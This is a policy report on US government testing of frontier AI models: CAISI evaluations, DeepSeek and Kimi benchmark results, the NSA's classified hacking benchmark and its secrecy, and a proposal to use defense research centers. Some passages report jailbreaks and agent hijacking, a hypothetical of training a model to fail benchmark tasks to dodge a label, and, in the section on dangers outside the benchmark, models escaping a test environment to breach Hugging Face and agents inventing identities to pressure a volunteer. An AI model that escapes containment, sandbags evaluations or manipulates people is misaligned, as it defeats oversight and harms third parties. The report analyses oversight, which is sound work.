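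Some tests require a classified setting because the questions are secret. A list of questions about a weapon could reveal which steps the government considers difficult, so testers cannot send it to a company's ordinary servers and need the model on the same secure network as the questions. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that CAISI will test the three companies' models in classified environments. NIST says only that the agreements "support" such testing, and it has assigned CAISI to lead the unclassified evaluations. NIST did not say in its announcement how many tests, if any, had taken place in classified settings.

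Finally, the testers tell the company what they found, and the company decides what to do. During critical periods, Anthropic kept daily channels open with CAISI and its British counterpart. After the testers found a broadly effective jailbreak, the company redesigned its safeguards to address the underlying weakness. CAISI could not have required this, because the agreements make improvements voluntary.

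Both success stories come from the companies' own posts. CAISI's notice, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (NIST, 2025), is three paragraphs long and refers readers to those posts for details. The posts are specific enough to be credible, but a company has little reason to publicize a flaw it decided not to fix.

### Recognizing a dangerous answer

A tester can often check a model's hacking ability by running the program it writes. Testers won't build a chemical weapon to check a model's instructions, so someone who understands such weapons has to read the instructions and judge them. A reader without that training would probably rate a long, alarming answer that is wrong at the crucial step as more dangerous than two dull sentences that explain why most attempts fail.

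CAISI's private biology test uses a simpler method. It measures whether a model complies with sensitive questions and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answers are accurate. That is adequate for testing safeguards, because a well-protected model should refuse whether or not its answers would be accurate. But the test cannot show how much a model would help someone make a weapon, because it counts false details the same as true ones.

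Classified knowledge is the other reason to involve national-security agencies. Staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, red-teamed Anthropic's Claude in a secure environment for a year. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the contents, and Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that monitors conversations.

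On hundreds of artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful ones and flagged no harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, whereas such conversations are rare in real use. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4 percent. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, although a further review that considered several conversations together identified them as harmless.

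The work on the filter combined the nuclear agency's knowledge of what to look for with the company's technical skill. The Pentagon could probably help in the same way with military hacking or chemical defense. But the filter work involved the Energy Department, and Anthropic's account does not mention TRAINS.

### What CAISI published about DeepSeek

CAISI has published far more about its tests of Chinese models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases its models' weights, so CAISI can run them on its own cloud servers without an agreement with the company. The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results.

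The first DeepSeek report, in September 2025, compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking | The best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than DeepSeek's best |
| Cost | One American model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance |
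| Hijacking | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaks | With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models |
| Political bias | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives |

The hijacking result is useful to any company choosing a model for an agent. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. The jailbreak result matters less for deliberate misuse, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards altogether.

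Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the report showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A tester whose boss wants American companies to win has a motive to choose tests that favor them. But CAISI's next DeepSeek report suggests that CAISI did not simply look for such results. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it considered comparable in both price and performance.

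That report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, appeared on May 1, 2026. It covers nine benchmarks in five fields. These are some of the scores, as percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated) |
| Translating programs into other languages (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
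| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100 | 92 | 97 |

CAISI combined the results with a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

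p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It converts ability to a scale on which 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93 percent chance.

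On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, it was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The results differ mainly because CAISI and DeepSeek chose different tests. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks but did much worse on hacking, abstract reasoning and PortBench.

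CAISI has the better argument about overall ability. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it had kept PortBench private, so DeepSeek could not have trained on the questions. But using a single ability score means assuming that the same tasks are hard for every model, and these models had different strengths. Someone who wanted help only with mathematics could reasonably ignore the eight-month figure.

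The lag may be shorter for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In July, CAISI similarly found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

These reports would let another laboratory check much of the work. The May report gives the settings, the scoring formula and the computing budget for each type of task. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly. The Pentagon published none of this for its medical exercise or its vetting of ChatGPT.

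### What Defense has contributed

It is much harder to find out what the Pentagon has done for CAISI. The public evidence supports only a few claims:

| Kind of help | What is documented | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Taskforce members regularly give feedback on evaluations | That the CDAO or NSA gave any of it |
| Evaluators | Staff from across the government may take part | That Defense staff have done so |
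| Test questions | Other federal agencies helped build some private benchmarks for the September 2025 report | That Defense was one of them |
| Secure facilities | The company agreements allow classified testing | That Defense supplied the computers or the site |

The U.S. Department of Commerce has told CAISI to coordinate with the Defense Department on evaluation methods and to conduct evaluations with it. The NSA has many skilled hackers and has been a member of the taskforce for two years, so it has probably offered some advice. But its involvement could range from designing a test to attending a meeting every few months.

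The best-documented work shows no sign of Pentagon help. OpenAI credits the ChatGPT Agent attack to a CAISI team with expertise in cybersecurity and agents. The DeepSeek V4 Pro report lists Arizona State University, OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation as sources of test material, but no defense office. Secrecy could partly explain the lack of defense credits, because a military hacker may not want to be named. But naming the agency would reveal little, since the government has already announced that the NSA and CDAO belong to the taskforce.

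One of CAISI's published tests suggests a good use for defense staff. In July 2026, it and the British institute tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack took 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed all of them in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven of ten. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* acknowledges that the network had no active defenders and that the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Military teams that defend real networks could defend the simulated one in a repeat of the test. If they stopped most of the successful attacks, the original scores would have overstated the danger to a well-guarded company.

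### A civilian lead with few powers

The main advantage of civilian leadership is that companies can deal with an agency that isn't negotiating to use their models in war. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, but the dispute had not prevented civilian testing by July, when CAISI published test results for Anthropic's models with their outer safeguards disabled. If the government's access to the models had depended on the Pentagon's contract, it might have lost that access.

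A civilian lead can also judge results by its own standard, which may differ from a military buyer's. A company would probably rather give an unprotected model to one agency than to ten, since each copy could be stolen.

Companies can still refuse. NIST says they "frequently" supply models with reduced safeguards, which means they sometimes do not. More experts on the taskforce would not help CAISI test a model it never received. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the May agreements and CAISI's role in bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis". That support makes cooperation easier, but it is weak evidence that the testing is strict enough.

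The number of evaluations is also hard to interpret. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40, including some of unreleased models. That is about two a month since the 2024 agreements, a respectable rate for a small staff. But one evaluation could be an afternoon of running a benchmark or several weeks of expert red-teaming, and several could cover the same model. Borrowed specialists could deepen the work, although the CDAO's Responsible AI Division was itself badly understaffed in early 2026.

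Few of these evaluations have led to public reports on American models. The AI Security Institute lists a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1, which the American and British institutes published in December 2024. More recently, American models have appeared mainly as comparisons in reports on Chinese ones. In the GLM-5.2 report, for example, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on a test of writing programs that exploit software flaws, while GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. Despite a reported halt to CAISI's research publishing, NIST was seeking comments in December 2026 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

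CAISI has good reasons to keep some results private. A report on an unreleased model could expose a company's plans or help attackers find the model's weaknesses. But after the model's release, CAISI could at least publish the dates of access, the safeguards it was able to turn off, the subjects it tested, the agencies that helped and whether the company fixed the problems. That would let outsiders judge the taskforce's work without seeing any dangerous answers.

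CAISI may also be able to get more access through government purchases. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, has an AI platform for federal agencies called USAi. CAISI has a memorandum with GSA to support evaluations when GSA selects models for the platform. GSA could make testing with reduced safeguards a condition of joining it. As with the Pentagon's contracts, this would work only for companies that want the government's business.

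## The NSA's classified benchmark for commercial models

The NSA is one of more than ten agencies on the TRAINS Taskforce that advise its civilian chair. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave the agency more authority over a narrower subject. The NSA's director now decides which commercial models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models", whether or not the Pentagon buys them.

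### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) required the Treasury Department, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to create, within 60 days, a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The three agencies also had to determine the threshold above which a model is covered. They had to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, among others.

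The NSA director then makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director (who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House), the president's science adviser, CISA and other Pentagon officials. NIST is not on this second list. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI* is a set of expert comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In it, Rosen and O'Brien interpret "such a determination" to mean that the agencies set the threshold together and the director applies it to each model. But the phrase could also refer to the threshold itself, in which case the director would both set it and apply it.

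The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Public release may come later. Suppose a company finishes a model on September 1. The government could have access through September, selected banks and power companies could use the model in October to find flaws in their own software, and the public might get it in November.

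| Step | Who acts | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Build the benchmark and set the threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | No |
| Decide that a model is covered | NSA director | No |
| Give the government early access | Developer | Yes |
| Choose the trusted partners | Developer and government together | Yes |

Section 3 ends by saying that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

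Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes a post by Christopher Koopman, head of the technology policy group Abundance Institute, on the difference between the second and third steps: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right about the order's wording, but the NSA needs evidence before it can label a model. It cannot run its benchmark on an unreleased model that the company won't share. It could test the model after release, as any customer could, but the company's filters might block some of the hacking tasks and lower the score. A company that refuses access can therefore delay the label and might avoid it.

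The order attaches no penalty to the label and does not guarantee that the company will hear about it, since the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate". A company that disagrees cannot use the order to challenge the decision, because under section 5 the order creates no rights enforceable in court. The label could still lead an insurer to charge more to cover the model's users, for example, or the Commerce Department might cite it as grounds for export controls.

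### How the NSA came to lead

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The company shared the model with about 150 organizations involved in cyber defense so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5, which had similar abilities. The administration, which had mostly opposed regulating AI, now wanted early access to such models.

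The intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test commercial models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*. Commerce already had CAISI and its agreements with companies. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking. He thought Commerce should have a role too.

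The NSA has a stronger case than CAISI on skill. Its staff know how real intruders work and are more likely to know whether a foreign government is already exploiting a flaw that a model has found. But the NSA also wants to use the models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* cites a New York Times report that the agency was trying Mythos on the defenses of American military networks and examining how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

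This conflict of interest probably doesn't distort the scores much, since the NSA gains little by pretending a strong model is weak. It matters more for the software flaws a model finds while the government has it. A software company would want to fix them all, but a spy agency might want to keep a few for its own use. Section 2 of the order created a clearinghouse, later named GOLD EAGLE, to coordinate the repair of software flaws, but it does not require the NSA to report what it finds during a model test. The order allows for limits on how the government uses a company's model, but any such limits would be in the framework for early access, which the White House has not published.

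An earlier version of the order would have given the government 90 days. Trump canceled the signing in May, hours before the ceremony, and told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead in AI. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the change to 30 days let companies take part without delaying their releases. He may be right, but the shorter period also leaves less time for testing. Theo Bearman, one of the IAPS experts, noted that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them.

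The NSA may also have several models to test at once. If five companies each produced a covered model every two months, and each test took the full 30 days, the agency would be testing two or three models on an average day. The order relies on existing budgets, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, and does not specify what resources the benchmark should get.

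### Ninety minutes in June

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce's export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This account comes from Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government. The bureau had never used its export powers in this way. Mythos 5 came back first for an undisclosed group of trusted partners, and the bureau lifted the controls entirely on June 30. Parts of the NSA had lost access too, which suggests the agency wasn't directing events.

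On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers at the government's request. The company said it did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). In July, the administration cleared the models for a broad launch.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argued that these steps together amounted to licensing because the government was deciding who could have a model and when. Groups on the right came to similar conclusions. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise", and *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer for the Foundation for American Innovation, said the order's voluntary program was really involuntary.

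The description is mostly fair. OpenAI had no legal duty under the order to wait, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market in an afternoon. A company in that position will probably agree to a request, regardless of section 3's wording on licensing. It is harder to show that the threat caused OpenAI's decision, since the company might have agreed anyway to stay on good terms with a large customer.

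Later records suggest that the practice continued after the first two cases, which occurred within one month and could have been a temporary reaction to Mythos. The records include messages from the government to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of these records, which omits the models' names and whether the NSA had tested them.

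The June episode provides little evidence about the quality of the NSA's benchmark, which wasn't due until August. According to Cato, Anthropic said it had tested Fable with government officials and received assurances that the model was safe. The government then justified the controls with verbal evidence and no report from an expert evaluation. A sound benchmark could have helped by giving Anthropic a specific result to answer. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government test able to detect dangerous abilities, even though the order rules out a mandatory system.

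The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but its main concern is abuse. Its hypothetical example is an administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, access to a powerful new model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but without a list of trusted partners, the public would have no way to find out.

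### Seven unpublished pages

The White House finished the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31, 2026, on time. On August 4, officials explained it to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which had not seen the details before that meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

Most public information comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but that the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

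The White House also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This timing is sensible for testing safeguards, since the tested version will closely resemble the one customers get, but less suitable for measuring hacking ability, which trained refusals could partly hide. The public does not know whether the NSA, like CAISI, asks for versions with fewer safeguards. A late test also gives a company little time to fix problems before its planned release.

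The exclusion of open-weight models is harder to defend. Section 3 of the order says only "an AI model", so the exclusion came from the framework. If the NSA finds that a closed model is dangerous after release, the developer can add filters or withdraw it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so testing it before release is more valuable.

Leaving open-weight models out of the framework is a problem mainly when an American company is about to release a powerful one. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers are very unlikely to volunteer them to the NSA. The agency can also download and test any open-weight model without permission once it is out. On the day of the White House meeting, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that he wanted American open-source models to become the world's first choice, according to Nextgov/FCW's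 *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*. If he succeeds, the framework will miss more of the important models. The policy may change, since *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) cites sources who said that officials were considering adding open-weight models.

The NSA wants more than the framework covers. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference in August. He did not name any companies or say whether the agency had received an unreleased model. "Access" could mean an ordinary account on a company's service, a copy on government computers, or permission to run security tests, and only the last two would help much with a benchmark. Kosiba was also speaking about using the models. In a June 5 memorandum, the president had directed national security agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff.

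Protect Democracy sued for the framework on September 1. That month, 132 pages of records arrived, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response to a narrowed request, although *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information) reported that the two sides had reached an agreement in September. The withheld records included the framework itself and a draft executive order discussing its legal basis.

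The government's reasons for not publishing the framework have changed. In August, a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In October, the government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified national security information. Either the official was mistaken or the government later classified at least part of it. The framework does not appear to have become public by December 2026.

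### What secrecy protects

The NSA has good reasons to hide the benchmark's questions. Some of the best tests of hacking ability would use flaws that nobody has fixed yet, or imitate the defenses of a military network. Publishing such tests would directly help attackers. Merve Hickok opposes the order's secrecy in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), but acknowledges that classification also stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

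Developers could also train their models on a public test. This usually raises a model's score, but a company that wants to avoid the label has a reason to lower it. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks, a model is covered if it solves at least 50, and a new model solves 60. If the company knew the tasks, it could train the model to fail 15 of the 60 it can solve. The model would then score 45 and avoid the label, although it could still break into almost every other system it could before.

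Both arguments apply to the benchmark's questions, not to how the program works. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The Pentagon's own practice supports him, since it publishes its manual for testing military AI but never shows developers the test data. CAISI likewise published scores from its private PortBench benchmark.

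Whether to keep the threshold secret is harder to decide. If companies knew that the limit was 50, they might aim for 49. But the framework lets a company ask whether a model under development is covered, so a company that submits several models can gradually work out roughly where the threshold is, while a newcomer can't. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes a similar complaint about the framework itself, which large companies saw and most open-source developers did not. The disadvantage may be small for now, since companies with less advanced models will probably not be covered, but it would affect a startup that was catching up with the leaders.

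Defenders of the secrecy also say the framework is still changing. Cairncross argued that a conventional regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" the government finished writing it. That is a fair objection to putting test scores into law, but the government could date and publish each version of a seven-page document.

### Errors that outsiders cannot find

Even if nobody cheats, a secret test can give the wrong result because the score depends on how many attempts the model gets at each task. Suppose a model solves each of the 100 tasks in 20 percent of its attempts. If the NSA gives it one attempt per task, it will solve about 20 tasks and fall well below the threshold of 50. If the NSA gives it ten independent attempts, the chance of solving any one task is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent, so it will solve about 89 tasks and be covered. The second test is closer to the situation of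 an attacker who can try repeatedly. The NSA could publish the number of attempts without revealing any of the tasks, and outsiders could then judge whether that number was sensible.

Chance can also affect the result when a model is near the threshold. A model with a 52 percent chance of solving each task would still solve fewer than 50 about 31 percent of the time. The NSA could reduce this problem by adding tasks or repeating the test for close cases, and it may already do so.

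Secrecy hides the mistake that is worse for the public, which is failing to label a dangerous model as covered. The model's company has no reason to report the mistake, and nobody else sees the score. The opposite mistake is more likely to come to light, because a company that learns its model was wrongly covered has every reason to complain.

Many regulators both set a standard and apply it, so that alone is a less persuasive objection to the NSA's role. Hickok compares the role with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria and courts or independent experts can review the records. The operational test director also approves a plan and judges the result, but has to report to Congress. The order doesn't require any report to Congress on the NSA's decisions, not even an unclassified summary.

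Congress could still ask about the tests, since its intelligence committees oversee the NSA and can hold classified briefings. But committee members would need technical help to notice that a tester had given a model too few attempts. A second team with security clearances, from CAISI or a national laboratory, could repeat some of the tests and report any disagreements to the committees. That would catch many mistakes without revealing any test questions. It would do less for public trust, especially abroad, where many governments think the NSA spies on them. Bearman would go further and give qualified outside evaluators access to the models, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also calls for the order to rest on verifiable evidence.

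### The limits on CAISI's publishing

A public civilian test could provide another check on the classified one. If CAISI found that one model was much better at hacking than another, but the NSA labeled only the weaker one, Congress would have good reason to ask why. There might be an innocent explanation, such as the weaker model doing unusually well on a classified task.

That check became less likely in June, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser about reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He praised the NSA's expertise and supported its work on security, but asked the administration to let CAISI keep working and publish as much as possible. He argued largely on competitive grounds,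 saying that open findings help American researchers and developers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models in July, after Budd's letter, so the restriction, if it took the form he described, was not complete. The administration may have exempted Chinese models, relaxed the instruction or never given one as broad as the reports suggested. By November, the Associated Press was again reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research.

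CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 also weakens the case for keeping every score secret, because it included a hacking score for Mythos Preview, the model that prompted the order. An attacker learns little from that score beyond what was already clear from Anthropic's announcement, but a company can use it to decide how urgently to fix its software.

A better argument for some restraint is that if CAISI and the NSA used the same tasks, a detailed public report could reveal what the classified test measures. Conflicting public results might also confuse companies about which agency to listen to. The agencies could avoid the first problem by using different tasks. The second problem would be minor, and a disagreement might be the first sign that one of the tests was wrong.

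### Dangers outside the benchmark

The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone grow a dangerous virus would not be covered. The IAPS experts want the government to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as models' ability to automate AI research, when it decides which models to cover. CAISI can still test for biological and chemical risks under its agreements with companies, but those tests don't lead to the new label.

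The order also leaves out loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people running it. Suppose two models each solve 60 of the benchmark's 100 tasks, but one also breaks out of the test network and attacks a real company. They get the same score unless the testers also record what each model does without being asked.

Containing models during tests was already a practical problem by the summer of 2026. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions over about five days. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused,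 and the institute found no resulting harm. The NSA will need to contain the models it tests, and a log of their escape attempts would be worth reporting alongside the scores.

Models that companies keep for their own use are another gap. Joe O'Brien of IAPS notes that companies often use their most capable models internally long before release, and sometimes never release them. A company can ask the NSA about a model under development, but the 30-day period depends on a planned release, so it might never apply to a model that a company uses only to speed up its own research.

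The order also doesn't cover ordinary harm to consumers. A chatbot could give dangerous medical advice or encourage a teenager's self-harm without being good at hacking. The NSA is poorly suited to test for this because it has no special knowledge of patients or children. A health or consumer agency would be a better choice, but the order gives neither a role in testing.

Civil liberties are more directly connected to the NSA's work. Hickok points out that the order doesn't mention privacy, though it gives the government early access to systems trained on huge amounts of data about ordinary people. A model that can search a network for weak passwords may also be good at searching millions of messages for a person's political views. Kosiba said that people at the NSA would always "double-, triple-check" that its use of AI was legal. Existing surveillance laws still apply, but an internal check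 gives outsiders no more evidence than a classified score does. The framework could at least forbid the NSA to use a model for surveillance while it has the model for testing. If it already does, publishing that rule would reassure people with no obvious harm to security.

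## Proposals to lend defense research centers and test ranges

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps write the benchmark for hacking ability and then decides which models exceed the threshold. Another organization could run the tests between those two steps. The Pentagon already pays research centers whose staff have security clearances, and a proposal from October 2026 would have these centers assess commercial models. The Pentagon also has cyber ranges, closed networks on which an AI agent could attack realistic targets without harming anyone.

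### What a research center may do for outsiders

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a laboratory or institute that a university, nonprofit or company runs under a long-term contract, mainly for one sponsoring government agency. As of February 2026, 12 agencies sponsored 41 centers, according to *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026). The Energy Department had 16 and the Defense Department 10. The arrangement dates from World War II, when the government wanted scientists it could not easily hire. Many federal limits on pay and hiring don't apply to the centers, because contractors run them.

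A center also gets unusual access to the government's sensitive data and companies' trade secrets. A center that reviewed designs from three drone makers for the Pentagon, for example, could use what it learned to outbid all three on the next contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* therefore requires centers to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose their affairs to their sponsors. A center can work for others only under the Economy Act or another suitable law, and only when the private sector does not offer the same work.

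A Pentagon sponsor must also approve all of a center's work before it goes on contract. Every year since 1993, Congress has barred the Pentagon from establishing new centers, and it caps the staff years that existing centers can spend on Pentagon work. These rules stem partly from complaints by contractors who want the business and partly from "mission creep", in which a center gradually takes on jobs outside its original purpose. Testing commercial chatbots for a civilian agency could easily look like mission creep.

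### The four candidates

The October proposal names four centers. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) gives their operators and sponsors:

| Center | Operator | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Engineering Center | MITRE | Under secretary for research and engineering |
| Lincoln Laboratory | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Under secretary for research and engineering |
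| Software Engineering Institute | Carnegie Mellon University | Under secretary for research and engineering |
| Center for Communications and Computing | Institute for Defense Analyses | NSA |

MITRE, which photographed the adversarial patches for DARPA's GARD program, also maintains ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' techniques, and ATLAS, a similar catalog of attacks on AI. Lincoln Laboratory has experience more relevant to testing an AI model's hacking ability. In 1998 it simulated an Air Force base's network for DARPA, hid attacks in the traffic, and measured how many various detection programs found. Testing a model would require a similar network, with the model as the attacker.

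The Software Engineering Institute has helped companies deal with software flaws since 1988. It also helped the Pentagon develop a cybersecurity certification for contractors, which the October proposal cites as a precedent. That work shows the institute can write standards and train people, but it is weaker evidence that the institute can test a frontier model in a month. A separate memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, points out that the institute's AI work focuses on defense rather than on comprehensive evaluation of frontier models.

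The Institute for Defense Analyses center in the proposal does mathematics and computing for the NSA, much of it secret. The institute's long experience with weapons tests is at another of its centers, the Systems and Analyses Center. The May 2025 order interrupted that center's work for the operational test office.

### One model, five steps

On October 9, 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published the proposal by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, one of its policy fellows. Liu modeled it on FedRAMP, the government's program for authorizing cloud services. A FedRAMP assessor examines a service and reports on its security, but a federal official decides whether to accept the risk.

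The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes the full plan. Suppose a company offers a new model for assessment on September 1. The agencies have already written the classified benchmark. The Pentagon issues a task order to, say, Lincoln Laboratory, and the company gives the laboratory access under a confidentiality agreement. The laboratory tests the model on isolated computers and keeps complete logs. It then sends its sponsor a classified report that rates the model on each standard as exceeding the threshold, not exceeding it, or undetermined. The NSA director reads the report and decides whether the model is covered.

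The testing itself may take up only part of the month. This invented schedule assumes that everyone has to finish within 30 days:

| Work | Planned days | Days if the paperwork is slow |
|---|---:|---:|
| Task order and confidentiality agreement | 5 | 14 |
| Moving the model and setting up | 4 | 4 |
| Testing | 12 | 3 |
| Writing and reviewing the report | 5 | 5 |
| NSA decision | 4 | 4 |

Nine extra days of paperwork would leave three days for testing. The Pentagon could avoid most of this delay by signing standing agreements with the centers and the companies before any model is ready.

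It is also unclear when the 30 days would begin. The order's period of early access applies to models the NSA has already found to be covered, but Liu wants the centers to supply the evidence for that finding. If a center took 30 days to test a model and the government then used its full 30 days of access, the company might have to wait 60 days before giving the model to trusted partners. To avoid that delay, the centers would have to start testing while the model was still in development, when its abilities might change.

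The "undetermined" verdict is a good idea because it keeps a close result from looking certain. In the earlier example of 100 tasks and a threshold of 50, the laboratory could not say with 95 percent confidence which side of the threshold a model belonged on if it scored from 41 to 59, even if the tasks were a fair sample of hacking problems. Using 400 tasks would roughly halve that range. Liu does not specify what the NSA director should do with an undetermined model, so the director could label every such model covered, or none.

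### What it would cost

Liu suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The centers would begin with 15 to 30 evaluations a year, so each evaluation would cost about $0.7 million to $3.3 million once the program was running. These estimates are rough, and Liu acknowledges that firm ones would have to come from the Pentagon and the centers.

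The staffing estimate is 38 to 58 staff years annually:

| Work | Staff years |
|---|---:|
| Evaluating models | 20–30 |
| Building secure test systems | 12–18 |
| Writing and delivering reports | 6–10 |

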